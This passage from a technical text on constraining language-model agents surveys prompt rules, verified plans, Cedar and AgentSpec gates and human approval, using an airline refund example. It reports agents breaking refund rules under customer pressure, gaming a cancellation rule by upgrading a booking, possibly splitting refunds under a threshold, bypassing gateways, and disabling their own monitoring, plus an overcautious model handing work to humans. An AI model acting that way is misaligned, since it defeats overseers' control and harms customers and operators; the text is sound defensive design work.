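Strict prevention is most justified when a violation causes irreversible harm, because a penalty comes only after the event. Scale also strengthens the case for it. A norm that tolerates occasional human violations may break down when an agent violates it whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. At a 3% chance of inspection, a commuter who skips the $4 ticket saves an average of $1. A company whose software makes the same choice on 100,000 trips saves about $100,000.

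*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* tries to combine the two positions in a planner for a simulated self-driving car. Most traffic rules carry a penalty of one to three points. In normal mode, the planner minimises penalties first and travel time second, and in emergency mode it does the reverse. The person or system in control of the car sets the mode, so the planner cannot switch to emergency mode to justify speeding. On one route, the normal plan took 67 units of time and incurred no penalties. The emergency plan took 30 units and incurred 15 points, partly for entering a road marked "Do not enter" and for driving at 85 mph where the limit was 25.

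The planner rejects any plan that would break a rule protecting pedestrians or children getting off school buses, even in an emergency. In one emergency test, the car stopped for pedestrians on a crossing, while an earlier planner that looked for the plan with the fewest steps drove straight on.

This division is sensible, but its value depends on which rules the designers protect. Driving at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone also endangers people, yet the penalty here is only three points. Emergency mode also puts time strictly first, so the car will commit any number of ordinary violations to save a single unit of time. The paper suggests another mode, in which the car must arrive by a given time with as few penalties as possible, which seems better for most emergencies. Planning took roughly 4 to 19 seconds in the traffic tests, which would be acceptable for an airline handling a complicated refund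 but too slow for a car that has to react to traffic.

The dispute concerns only disobedience that requires a forbidden action. A gate blocks actions but never forces them, so the robot guide dog can stand still whatever gate it has. The speeding taxi, however, must be able to do something forbidden. An airline can therefore let its agent decline an instruction that looks harmful while still blocking every unapproved refund above $200.

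But blocking an action is not always safe. Suppose a hospital asks the airline's agent for the emergency contact of an unconscious passenger. N3 forbids the disclosure, and the agent could not take it back if the caller turned out to be an impostor. But the passenger might suffer irreversible harm if the agent refuses. The airline could write an exception for hospitals, though the agent would then need a way to verify that the caller works for one. The airline could also keep a staff member on call to approve the disclosure. The gate would then check for a genuine approval, as it does under N1.

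## Constraining the plans of language-model agents

A programmer can filter a BDI agent's plans because they exist before the agent runs. A language model writes its plan as it goes, and often acts without writing one. When a passenger asks for a $300 refund, the airline can't suppress plans that contain an unapproved payment, because no plans were stored beforehand.

Developers have four substitutes, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. They can put the rules in the prompt, use a separate module to determine what is permitted, check each tool call as the model generates it, or have the model write a complete plan that a program then verifies.

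### Rules in the prompt

The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counts 5 of 14 production policy layers that rely on the model itself to comply. These include the CLAUDE.md file of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the rules files of Cursor, another coding tool. Both contain ordinary prose that the agent reads along with its task.

Users' rules usually end up in such files because a policy's format tends to depend on who writes it, and the format determines what can enforce it. Users write English, which a policy engine cannot evaluate, so the model has to enforce it. Developers write configuration files or code, which an ordinary program can apply. The survey concludes that users cannot get reliable enforcement without becoming developers, but two of the four policy layers it attributes to end users do not depend on the model. These are Claude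 Code's list of blocked commands and a set of permission flags in GitHub's Copilot. A user can maintain a short list of forbidden commands, but such a list cannot express a rule like "no health information without need".

How well a model follows a written rule depends heavily on the rule. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites one evaluation in which coding agents complied with individual policies 80% to 86% of the time. In another it cites, four models never complied with rules that required them to reject a contribution to a software project, even when the prompt contained the exact rule. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent that guides people through reflection exercises. Changing countable rules, such as a limit on the length of replies, changed the agent's behaviour. But when its prompt called for gently challenging follow-up questions, it asked them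 only 1.2% of the time. An airline agent that behaved similarly might follow a length limit in its emails but never question a doubtful refund request.

A model can also know a rule and apply it wrongly. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) gave three models a decision rule for playing poker hands, which did not reliably improve adherence in any of them. Claude Haiku knew the rule but had trouble applying it. Under N1, a model will rarely miss that 300 is more than 200, but it is more likely to misjudge whether a supervisor's "fine, go ahead" referred to this refund or the previous one.

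Agents follow rules less reliably when customers pressure them. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a retailer's policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card. A simulated customer, instructed to threaten a complaint, had paid by credit card but wanted the refund sent to PayPal. The model tried to send it there. It followed every rule in 93% of ordinary retail tasks, but in only 24% of those where the customer wanted something forbidden.

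These tests may also overstate how well models follow policies. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) points out that most such tests use one short policy for many tasks, so a model may have learned it from repeated exposure. A company's own manual is longer, and the model has to read it rather than rely on memory.

### A separate module for what is permitted

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object to letting one model decide both what would achieve the goal and what is allowed. They call this the flattening problem. They argue that nobody can then see which consideration prevailed, or correct the model's view of what is allowed without disturbing everything else it does.

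In the GRACE architecture, a Moral Module applies explicit rules to determine which kinds of action are permitted, such as "report a risk of self-harm". A Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, then picks a concrete action that serves its goal within those limits, such as phoning a particular number. A Guard blocks the action if it is not of a permitted kind. A Moral Advisor outside the system, who may be a person or a committee, corrects the rules when the system handles a case badly.

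The rules are expressed as prioritised reasons in a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. A reason has the form P(X) → φ(X), meaning that fact P about X counts in favour of action φ. A stronger reason can override a weaker one, much as in the defeasible rules described earlier.

In the paper's example, a therapy assistant starts with two reasons. If information is sensitive, the assistant should protect it. If the patient expresses a wish, the assistant should follow it, and this second reason has priority over the first.

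1. The patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, so the module tells the assistant to protect it, and the assistant does nothing to help.
2. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the danger. The module adds a third reason, that foreseeable harm should be reported, and ranks it above privacy.
3. In a later version of the case, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. Nobody has ranked this wish against the duty to report, so the module permits either, and the agent decides.
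4. If the agent decides to report and proposes a phone call, the Guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

Jahn and colleagues present the third step as an advantage, because a neural network can estimate how serious the danger is. But the architecture was meant to avoid relying on the agent's opaque judgement for such decisions, and this step relies on it for the hardest one. An organisation could instead require a person to decide whenever two unranked reasons conflict. The second step also has a drawback, since the advisor corrects the rules only after the assistant has failed a patient.

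For the airline, the module could record that the passenger's wish was a reason to pay $300 and that the missing approval outweighed it, which would give a supervisor something specific to dispute. The Guard's task would be easy, because a call to the refund tool is plainly not a request for approval. Deciding whether a sentence in an email belongs to the kind "respects the passenger's privacy" would be much harder. Proofs of concept of GRACE exist for a reinforcement-learning agent and a language model, but the full evaluation is still to come, so nobody knows how often the Guard would be wrong or how much useful work the system would prevent.

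### Checking a call while the model writes it

Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, enforces rules about the order of tool calls, which developers write with five predicates. `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` requires a later one, and `Seq` requires two calls to occur in a given sequence. `Forall` restricts every call to a tool, and `Exists` requires at least one call. Rules can also refer to facts in a tool's database, such as who owns an order.

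Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic. If the airline had an approval tool, N1 would say that for every step t:

```
if    tool(t) = pay_refund and amount(t) > 200
then  there is an earlier step s with
      tool(s) = get_approval and output(s) = "approved"
      and booking(s) = booking(t) and amount(s) = amount(t)
```

Suppose the model starts writing a call to issue a $300 refund without approval. As it writes the tool's name and arguments, Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type. Once the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and passes the record and the rules to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. These formulas cannot, because the record contains no approval before the refund and no later action can add one there. Agent-C deletes the call, including the tool's name, and has the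 model generate another while penalising a repeat of the same violation. The model might now request approval instead. If its calls keep breaking the rules, Agent-C stops retrying for that step and adds an error message to the prompt.

Z3 tests whether some continuation of the record would comply, the condition Ray calls an acceptable history. If N5 were an `After` rule requiring a message after each refund, Agent-C would allow the refund because the message could still come. If the model then tried to finish without sending one, Agent-C would mark the session as ending in error, but it could not send the message. The proof that Agent-C works covers every tool call it releases and every session that ends normally.

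Deleting part of a call requires access to the model's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). Developers have these for open-weight models, but commercial providers do not expose them in full. With Claude or GPT-5, Agent-C therefore waits for a complete call, checks it, and prompts the model again if the call fails the check. This is in effect a gate with automatic retries, and it gives the same guarantee as deleting. In tests of both versions on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the version that prompts again completed 36.5% of retail tasks, compared with 42.1% for the version that deletes. It also discarded about 257 tokens per turn instead of 18.

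The main evaluation used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which another model plays the customer. In the table, conformance is the share of tasks with no violation, and utility is the share that the agent completed with no violation. Each cell gives the figure without Agent-C, then with it.

| Model | Tasks | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
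| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

Agent-C also prevented all harm in 34 tasks where the customer pursued a forbidden goal. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 29% of the retail tasks. Tasks took longer under Agent-C, averaging 480 seconds with Qwen3-32B, compared with 333 seconds for the unrestricted agent.

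Conformance rose much more than utility in the airline tasks. GPT-5 gained 29 points of conformance but only 5 points of utility. Most of the tasks in which it stopped breaking rules therefore still ended with the customer's problem unsolved, because the model has to work out the right call itself after a wrong one is blocked.

The guarantee also depends on what the record contains. For rules that require a customer's consent, the researchers gave the agent an extra tool whose only function is to record that consent. If the model called this tool without asking the customer, the record would still satisfy the rule. The airline should take approvals from the supervisor's own system, which the model cannot write to.

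### Verifying a whole plan before it starts

Under Agent-C, an agent may take several permitted steps before reaching one that is forbidden. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a plan before it acts. Preparing the system for a new domain takes a few hours. A language model drafts formal rules from the policy, along with the conditions that must hold before and after each tool runs, and a person corrects them.

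A plan consists of states joined by transitions. A transition can perform one action and may have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that determines whether the agent may take that transition.

In the paper's example, a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. The agent must first check that no flight in the reservation has already been flown, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The model writes this plan:

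| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Fetch the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate the hours since booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | None | Cancel, if 24 hours or less; otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

The plan never checks whether the customer has already flown, so somebody who booked a return trip last night and flew out this morning could cancel the whole reservation.

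Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, an existing program for proving properties of software, which examines every path through the plan without calling any tool. Dafny first checks that the condition for running a tool in a given state, such as having a valid reservation number, follows from the guard and everything known on reaching that state.

Dafny then checks progress, meaning that every state is reachable and the guards leaving it cover every case, so that the agent never gets stuck. This plan passes because a booking is either at most 24 hours old or older.

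The plan fails the policy check. Dafny keeps an imaginary log of the calls along each path and checks it against the rules at the end. On the path to "Done", the log contains a cancellation but no earlier check for flown flights. Soteria rejects the plan and reports the failed rule to the model.

The new plan needs both the missing call and a guard that allows cancellation only after the call confirms that nobody has flown, because the rule requires that confirmation. The model gets up to eight retries. If no plan passes completely, Soteria uses the one that came closest and warns the model about the rules it could not verify.

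The model then carries out the plan, which it receives as a flowchart of the remaining steps. If the booking is 26 hours old, the branch leading to cancellation disappears. The model may still depart from the plan, so a gate checks each call against the same rules. If the model tries to cancel right after the lookup, the gate blocks the call and returns the name of the missing check, which the flowchart also shows as the next step. The model can then run the check and cancel. A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan, but it would stop the agent from looking up a second reservation the customer mentioned along the way.

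Planning ahead also helps with duties such as N5, which a gate cannot enforce. Dafny can reject any plan in which a path pays a refund and ends without a message to the passenger. But if the model abandons a good plan after paying, Soteria can only detect the missing message at the end.

The verifier rejects plans that contain loops, and its proofs hold only if the tools behave as described. If a tool's result contradicts its description, Soteria stops the run.

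### How much the plan contributes

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 from an airline, 114 from a shop and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks such as editing files and documents. Soteria broke no rules, while no alternative avoided violations in more than 93% of tasks. On average, Soteria completed 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as the best alternative.

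| Model | Airline: best alternative | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best alternative | Retail: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% |

Soteria's perfect conformance score does not show that its formal rules capture the written policy. Its gate blocks exactly the violations that the researchers counted, so it should score 100% whenever the software works. The researchers also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

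An example from He and colleagues suggests a gap in their formal rule on eligibility. An agent without guardrails upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. They describe this as a workaround that the policy does not permit. But their rule accepts any earlier lookup that shows business class, so an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and then cancelled it would seem to comply. Alcaraz warns about this kind of norm avoidance in learning agents.

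The higher success rate is more informative, though several things could explain it. The researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks and counted violations:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
| Verification added | 10 | 24 |
| Ready-made sub-plans added | 12 | 22 |
| Gate added | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the plans barely reduced violations. With the sub-plans, 65 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans passed verification, so most of the remaining violations probably happened because the model did not follow its plan. The gate also produced most of the improvement in success, especially for Gemini 3 Flash, whose success rate rose from 38% to 62%.

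Plans seem to help most when a model is too cautious. In the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without guardrails made the required change in only 57% of the cases that needed one, and it passed 23 tasks to a human. With Soteria's plans, it made the change every time. No experiment tested Soteria's gate without a plan, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from planning. The nearest comparison is with AgentSpec, which checks each action against rules. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Soteria retried planning only three times in those runs, but the larger gains in the main results come from single runs.

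The sub-plans, which are verified procedures for standard jobs such as cancelling or refunding, may also explain part of the gain, since none of the competing systems had them. Without the sub-plans, 38 of 60 plans passed verification. Soteria gives a language model something like the plan library of a BDI agent.

Soteria makes airline tasks more expensive because it writes a new plan after each message from the customer. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without guardrails. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43. But Opus also completed fewer of them, 18.6% with Soteria compared with 30.2% without guardrails, ignoring rule violations. Some of the broken rules were precautions, such as reading a file back after writing it, and an organisation might reasonably prefer more finished work to perfect compliance with those.

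### Should the rules be inside the agent's reasoning?

*Think Before You Act* argues that building governance into an agent's reasoning produces "more consistent, explainable, and robust" compliance than enforcing it from outside. It draws on research finding that employees follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them than when they only fear getting caught. In its system, a program fetches the relevant rules before each action. The model states its intended action, reasons about the rules, and then proceeds, corrects itself or refers the decision to a person.

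The system made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs, covering four situations in a retailer's supply chain. The experiment included no outside enforcer, so it cannot show that embedded rules are more consistent than outside enforcement. Orders above $10,000 needed human approval, but in one of ten runs the model failed to refer a $45,000 order to a person. It had retrieved the right rules and identified the conflict, but still reached the wrong conclusion. A gate that compares the order's value with the limit would have stopped the order every time.

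A better argument for embedded rules is that a model can apply a rule's purpose to cases its author did not foresee, while a formal rule applies only as written. N4 depends on this kind of judgement. But the paper's evidence for the argument is weak. In its example, an agent declined to contact an unregistered supplier, but the written rule already prohibited that contact and a lookup in the register would have caught it.

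The comparison with employees is also strained, because the model has not internalised the rules. The program inserts them into the prompt again before each action. The model can misread or ignore them like any other text, and an attacker's instructions can compete with them. The paper acknowledges these weaknesses and recommends adding a deterministic check where an organisation needs certainty.

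Still, a check that only refuses can leave an agent stuck. The gate in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* therefore returns structured feedback with each refusal. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) goes further, using a second model that reads the policy and the whole conversation and suggests what the agent should do instead. This raised the share of airline tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also worked better than having the agent check itself, so a separate check seems to help even when a model performs it. But the second model can make mistakes, so it cannot guarantee N1.

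The airline should use both approaches, enforcing N1 and N2 with a gate and including the same norms in the prompt or plan as guidance. If the gate keeps blocking unapproved refunds, the airline will learn, before any money is paid out, that the agent is not following its instructions.

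## Checking each action before it runs

A gate can enforce N1 only if the agent cannot bypass it. Security engineers call such a gate a reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, introduced the idea for operating systems. The idea applies to language-model agents with little change.

### Three requirements for a gate

The US standards agency NIST includes the reference monitor in its catalogue of security controls, which CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

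- Every action goes through it. Otherwise an attacker, or an agent trying to finish its task, can use the unguarded route.
- The programs it controls cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely, so that no hidden flaw lets a forbidden action through.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a gate built to meet these requirements. The gate is the only connection between the model and the tool server, and it runs as a separate process so that the model cannot edit its rules. Each tool call passes through four layers of fixed checks, and a denial from any layer stops the call. Engineers can test them one at a time.

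The size requirement is a reason to use a policy engine instead of a second language model, because nobody can analyse every response a model might give. AWS has proved that the decision procedure of its policy language, Cedar, always follows the rules for combining verdicts described below. The gate in *Agenra* (2026) checks calls with a compiled core whose functions have machine-checked proofs. Such proofs cover the engine but not the airline's policy or the code that collects the facts.

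### A $240 refund, from call to verdict

Suppose a passenger asks for $240 back and the model calls the refund tool. The harness sends the call to the gate, which collects the facts that N1 depends on:

| Fact | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The customer-service agent | A login token from the airline's identity system |
| Action | Pay a refund | The tool's name in the call |
| Booking | K7Q2 | An argument written by the model |
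| Amount | 240 | An argument written by the model |
| Approval | None | The supervisors' approval system, which the gate searches by booking and amount |

The model cannot change the token or the approval record. It writes the amount, but this is safe because the payment system pays the same number that the gate checks. If the model wrote 190 to get past N1, the passenger would receive $190.

A rule is less safe when it relies on an argument that describes the world, because the model may supply a false description. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* also separates token data, which the model cannot manipulate, from tool inputs, which the model supplies. AWS adds that a rule can limit those inputs to allowed values, but an allowed value can still be false. One of its example rules refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, which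 it identifies from a list of product types in the tool call. Unless the discount tool checks that list against the actual order, a model could get the discount by leaving the limited-edition type off the list.

In Cedar, the airline could write N1 like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"customer_service",
  action == Action::"pay_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.amount <= 200 || context.approved
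};
```

A Cedar rule starts with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`. The scope, in brackets, states who may do what to which resource. The conditions follow in `when` and `unless` clauses, and `||` means "or". Here the resource can be any booking.

The amount is above 200 and there is no approval, so the condition is false. No other rule permits the refund, so Cedar returns "deny" and the gate refuses the call. If the model then sends a request to a supervisor, who approves $240 for this booking, the model can repeat the call. This time the gate finds the approval, Cedar returns "allow", and the gate passes the call to the payment system.

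### How Cedar combines rules

Cedar evaluates every rule against the request, and each result is true, false or an error. If any `forbid` rule is true, Cedar denies the request. Otherwise, it allows the request only if at least one `permit` rule is true. The order of the rules doesn't matter. A `forbid` rule with no conditions shuts off every tool, which is useful in an emergency.

Cedar ignores a rule that produces an error. Cedar's designers considered denying the request instead, but a system that worked well with 100 rules might then refuse everything after somebody added a faulty 101st. The drawback is that Cedar also ignores a faulty `forbid` rule.

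This makes an outage of the approval system dangerous again if the airline permits all refunds and writes N1 as a `forbid` on unapproved ones above $200. If a request has no `approved` field, the `forbid` rule produces an error, so Cedar skips the rule and allows the $240 refund. With the `permit` version above, the same error leaves no rule that allows the refund, so Cedar denies it. A $150 refund still goes through because Cedar doesn't check the approval once the first half of the condition is true.

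A check "fails open" if a fault lets actions through and "fails closed" if a fault stops them. N1 should fail closed, since the airline can pay a delayed refund later but may never recover a mistaken one. A tool that warns passengers about cancelled flights might do less harm by failing open. To make N1 fail closed, the airline should put its condition in the permission. Cedar's response also lists any rules that produced errors, so the gate can refuse a refund whenever a `forbid` rule appears on that list.

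### Cedar at Amazon's gateway

AWS sells a gate of this kind as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the gate's full release on 3 March. AgentCore's gateway sits between agents and tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Once the airline attaches a policy engine to the gateway, the gateway blocks every tool call that no rule permits.

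AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how the system checks a $450 refund. The gateway takes the user's identity from the login token, the action from the tool's name, and the order number and amount from the call's arguments. The resource is the gateway. A rule permits the user "refund-agent" to pay refunds below $500, so Cedar allows the call.

N1 takes more work because it depends on a supervisor's approval. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, ordinary rules can use the token's contents and the tool's arguments but no other facts about the request. The airline could therefore put a program called an interceptor in front of the policy engine to look up the approval and add it to the request, as long as the interceptor overwrites anything the model has put in that field. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a similar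 design, in which an interceptor checks which tools a customer's users may access and issues a new token with narrower claims before Cedar evaluates the call. AgentCore also accepts rules about earlier calls in the same session, such as one that requires an approval before a transfer.

The gateway hides tools that the policy would never let the agent use. The refund tool stays visible because the policy permits some refunds. AWS argues that a model cannot try to call a tool it has no information about. The model might guess a hidden tool's name, but the gateway would still refuse the call.

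AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* warns that the gateway always allows MCP prompts and resources, which are texts and data that a server offers for reading. If the airline published its booking records as resources, the agent could read all of them whatever the policy said. The airline should put the records behind a lookup tool instead.

### AgentSpec: rules that choose a response

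Cedar can only allow or deny a request. In AgentSpec, by Wang and colleagues, each rule also specifies what to do when it applies. N1 could look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger pay_refund
check
  above_200
  !approved_by_supervisor
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is an event, such as a tool call, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The checks are small functions that a developer or a language model writes, and the rule applies only if all of them hold. The exclamation mark means "not". AgentSpec then carries out one or more responses:

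- `user_inspection` asks a person whether to go ahead.
- `llm_self_examine` informs the model of the violation and has it plan a different action.
- `invoke_action` runs an action that the developer chose in advance, such as requesting approval.
- `stop` ends the task.

An airline that copied this rule would have to ask someone other than the user for approval, because the user in a customer-service chat is the passenger, who will approve their own $240 refund.

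AgentSpec allows any action that no rule covers. It runs inside the agent's program. In LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, it checks its rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. Running inside the program lets its rules respond to events that don't pass through a tool gateway, but it separates the rules from the agent less than a gateway does.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent in 2025. On a set of 750 risky instructions for a coding agent, they report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe runs. The agent tried to run 422 programs, but in two of the 25 risk categories its code did not contain the flaw in question. In the other 23, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so the result depends on careful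 expert reviewers as well as on the rules. Most of the unflagged programs had side-channel vulnerabilities, where code leaks secrets indirectly, for example through its running time.

AgentSpec eliminated all hazardous actions by a simulated household robot. Without it, the robot completed 79% of the risky tasks that involved breaking or dropping things and 69% of those that involved property damage. One rule, which stopped the robot from pouring liquid on anything outside a list of wettable objects, covered 96 of the 250 risky cases. But the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

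The hand-written driving rules passed all eight scenarios, but there were only eight, and the rules came from an earlier project that had studied the same scenarios. The rules for the other two agents also targeted risks the researchers knew about. The results show that AgentSpec can express and enforce a good rule, but they provide little evidence about risks that nobody has written a rule for.

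Evaluating the checks took on average 2.83 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose tasks took 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose tasks took 9.82 seconds. Asking a person or a model takes much longer.

### Where to intercept

A developer can put the check in the agent's loop, at a tool gateway, or in the operating system. *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* (2026) puts it in the loop, which submits each step of the model's plan to Cedar before carrying it out. A check in the loop is easy to add to an existing agent, but the agent's program has to call it before every action.

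At a gateway, a rule about refunds is simple to write because the call has a labelled amount. A coding agent's terminal commands give a gateway much less information, so *Tether* (2026), like ActPlane, checks what the programs do. It observes system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, infers actions such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and checks those actions against the policy. *AgentBouncer* (2026) can block one system call while the rest of the command continues. For example, it could stop an installer from reading a password file but still let it install the package. It refers requests that its standard profile doesn't cover to a language model.

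The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) inspects everything that enters or leaves the agent's isolated environment, whichever interface the agent uses. It can also hold file changes and outgoing messages until it has checked them, much like an edit automaton.

Checks at the operating system level cover more of the routes an agent could take, but may not be able to read the amount of a refund. The airline could combine the two levels by checking refunds at a tool gateway and having the operating system block every network connection except the one to that gateway.

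### What to tell the agent after a block

When AgentCore refuses an unapproved refund, it returns the error "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)". This gives the model no indication that a supervisor could approve the payment. A message such as "refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval" would be more helpful.

But the helpful message also reveals the threshold. The model might respond by paying two refunds of $120. Neither would break N1 as written, and the total would be well under N2's $500 limit. If the airline wants N1 to cover split payments, it needs a rule about the total refunded on a booking. Hiding the threshold is a poor substitute because a model can find it by trial and error.

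When its monitor refuses an action it has been holding, *Kairos* requires the monitor to tell the agent. Otherwise the agent would carry on as if the action had happened. The airline's agent, for example, might assure the passenger that the $240 was on its way.

A refusal can also leak information, a problem that *Causality Laundering* calls denial-feedback leakage. Suppose an attacker gets the agent to try sending a booking to one address after another. Under N3, the gate refuses every address except the passenger's own, so the first attempt it allows reveals the passenger's address to the attacker. The airline can give the agent only a short reason for each refusal, keep the details in its own log, and limit the number of attempts.

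The agent should also be able to tell whether the gate refused a call or failed to evaluate it. It makes sense to repeat the call after a failed evaluation, but after a refusal the agent should change something first. In *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, Jinno tested an early version of AgentCore's gate and found that a failed evaluation returned a different error from an ordinary denial.

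OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* recommends a stricter response when the company's own monitoring stops an agent for suspected misbehaviour. Developers should not retry automatically, but should keep the records and have the person responsible compare the agent's actions with the intended work. That person may also have to repair damage, because the monitoring runs alongside the agent and an action may finish before the monitoring detects a problem. This response would suit an agent that had tried the same forbidden payment ten times, but it would be excessive for one unapproved refund, where the agent only has to ask a supervisor.

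### When to ask a person

Asking a person to approve an action is among the most common safeguards. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found it in 15 of 21 production agent systems. That count doesn't measure how often approvers catch mistakes, though the survey treats it as evidence that people are a more reliable foundation than automated judgement. The survey also describes how approval can work badly. One request to reorganise some code can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file change or command. The survey compares these prompts to browser security warnings. In the research it cites, users clicked through more than 90% of those warnings without reading them.

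Many systems offer an "always allow" button to reduce interruptions. Each click permanently widens the agent's permissions, and no system in the survey has a principled way to narrow them again. A supervisor who clicked "always allow" on a refund would in effect repeal N1.

The number of requests therefore has to stay low enough for people to read them. Suppose the airline pays 1,000 refunds a day, of which 50 are above $200. At a minute each, the approvals N1 requires take 50 minutes of a supervisor's day. If the airline required approval for every refund, the work would take almost 17 hours, and supervisors would soon approve requests without looking. It is better to let exact rules handle small refunds and have a person decide only about large or irreversible actions. OpenAI likewise advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions, because its monitoring can miss problems.

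The approval screen should show the supervisor the fare and flight status recorded in the booking system, because a summary written by the model could repeat the mistake the supervisor is supposed to catch. Each approval should cover one booking and one amount, so that the agent cannot use it for another refund.

### How a correct gate can still fail

An agent may be able to bypass the gateway. If the program that runs the airline's agent also holds a password for the payment system, a script could pay refunds without any check. A browser tool creates the same risk if it is logged in to the staff website. The airline should give the payment password only to the gateway and configure the payment system to reject requests from anywhere else.

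Even when the policy engine works perfectly, the facts it relies on may be false. *Agenra* gives the example of a compromised directory that returns the wrong address, which the gate accepts because the policy treats the directory as trusted. For N3, anyone who could change a passenger's email address in the booking system could have the itinerary sent to themselves. The airline therefore has to protect the records its rules rely on as carefully as the rules themselves, and might require a fresh identity check before an address change takes effect.

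An action can also satisfy every rule and still do harm. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested an outside monitor on an agent that manages files. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and in 1,350 trials the agent deleted nothing outside its permitted scope. But in 31 of 42 trials designed to misuse the agent's legitimate authority, the agent deleted files within that scope. Similarly, N1 does not stop the airline's agent from paying $190 to a passenger who is owed nothing. The airline would need another rule, such as one requiring a refund to match a cancelled flight in the booking system.

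Finally, the agent may be able to change the policy or switch off the gate. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened their own safety monitoring during routine work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An agent with permission to edit the airline's policy files could remove N1 while tidying up the code. *Agenra* assumes that the agent can neither change the policy nor issue approvals. To make that true, the airline should give the agent's account no write access to the policy, the gateway's settings or the approval system. The same restriction should apply to any coding agent that maintains the airline's software, and a person should approve any policy change that agent proposes.

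## Rules that depend on earlier actions and on where data came from

A gate needs only the refund request and the supervisors' approval records to apply N1. It also needs a record of earlier refunds to apply N2, because whether a $150 request complies depends on what the account has already received that day.

N3 raises a similar problem about data. An email tool typically receives an address and some text. The sentence "the room is reserved from 3 to 7 May" is harmless if the agent took it from the recipient's own booking, but breaks N3 if it came from another passenger's. The earlier rule for N3 required the model to name the booking that each email draws on, and a model that has confused two passengers may name the wrong one.

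A gate can get the missing information by keeping a history of the agent's calls, by tracing which inputs may have influenced each call, or by trying out a command in a disposable copy of the system.

### A running total in Dogwood

In August 2026 Amazon released Dogwood, an open-source policy language that extends Cedar. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and Dogwood adds conditions about earlier actions, written in a block marked `temporal`. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter checks each temporal condition against the agent's history and adds the result to the request as an extra fact, and Cedar then allows or denies the request as usual.

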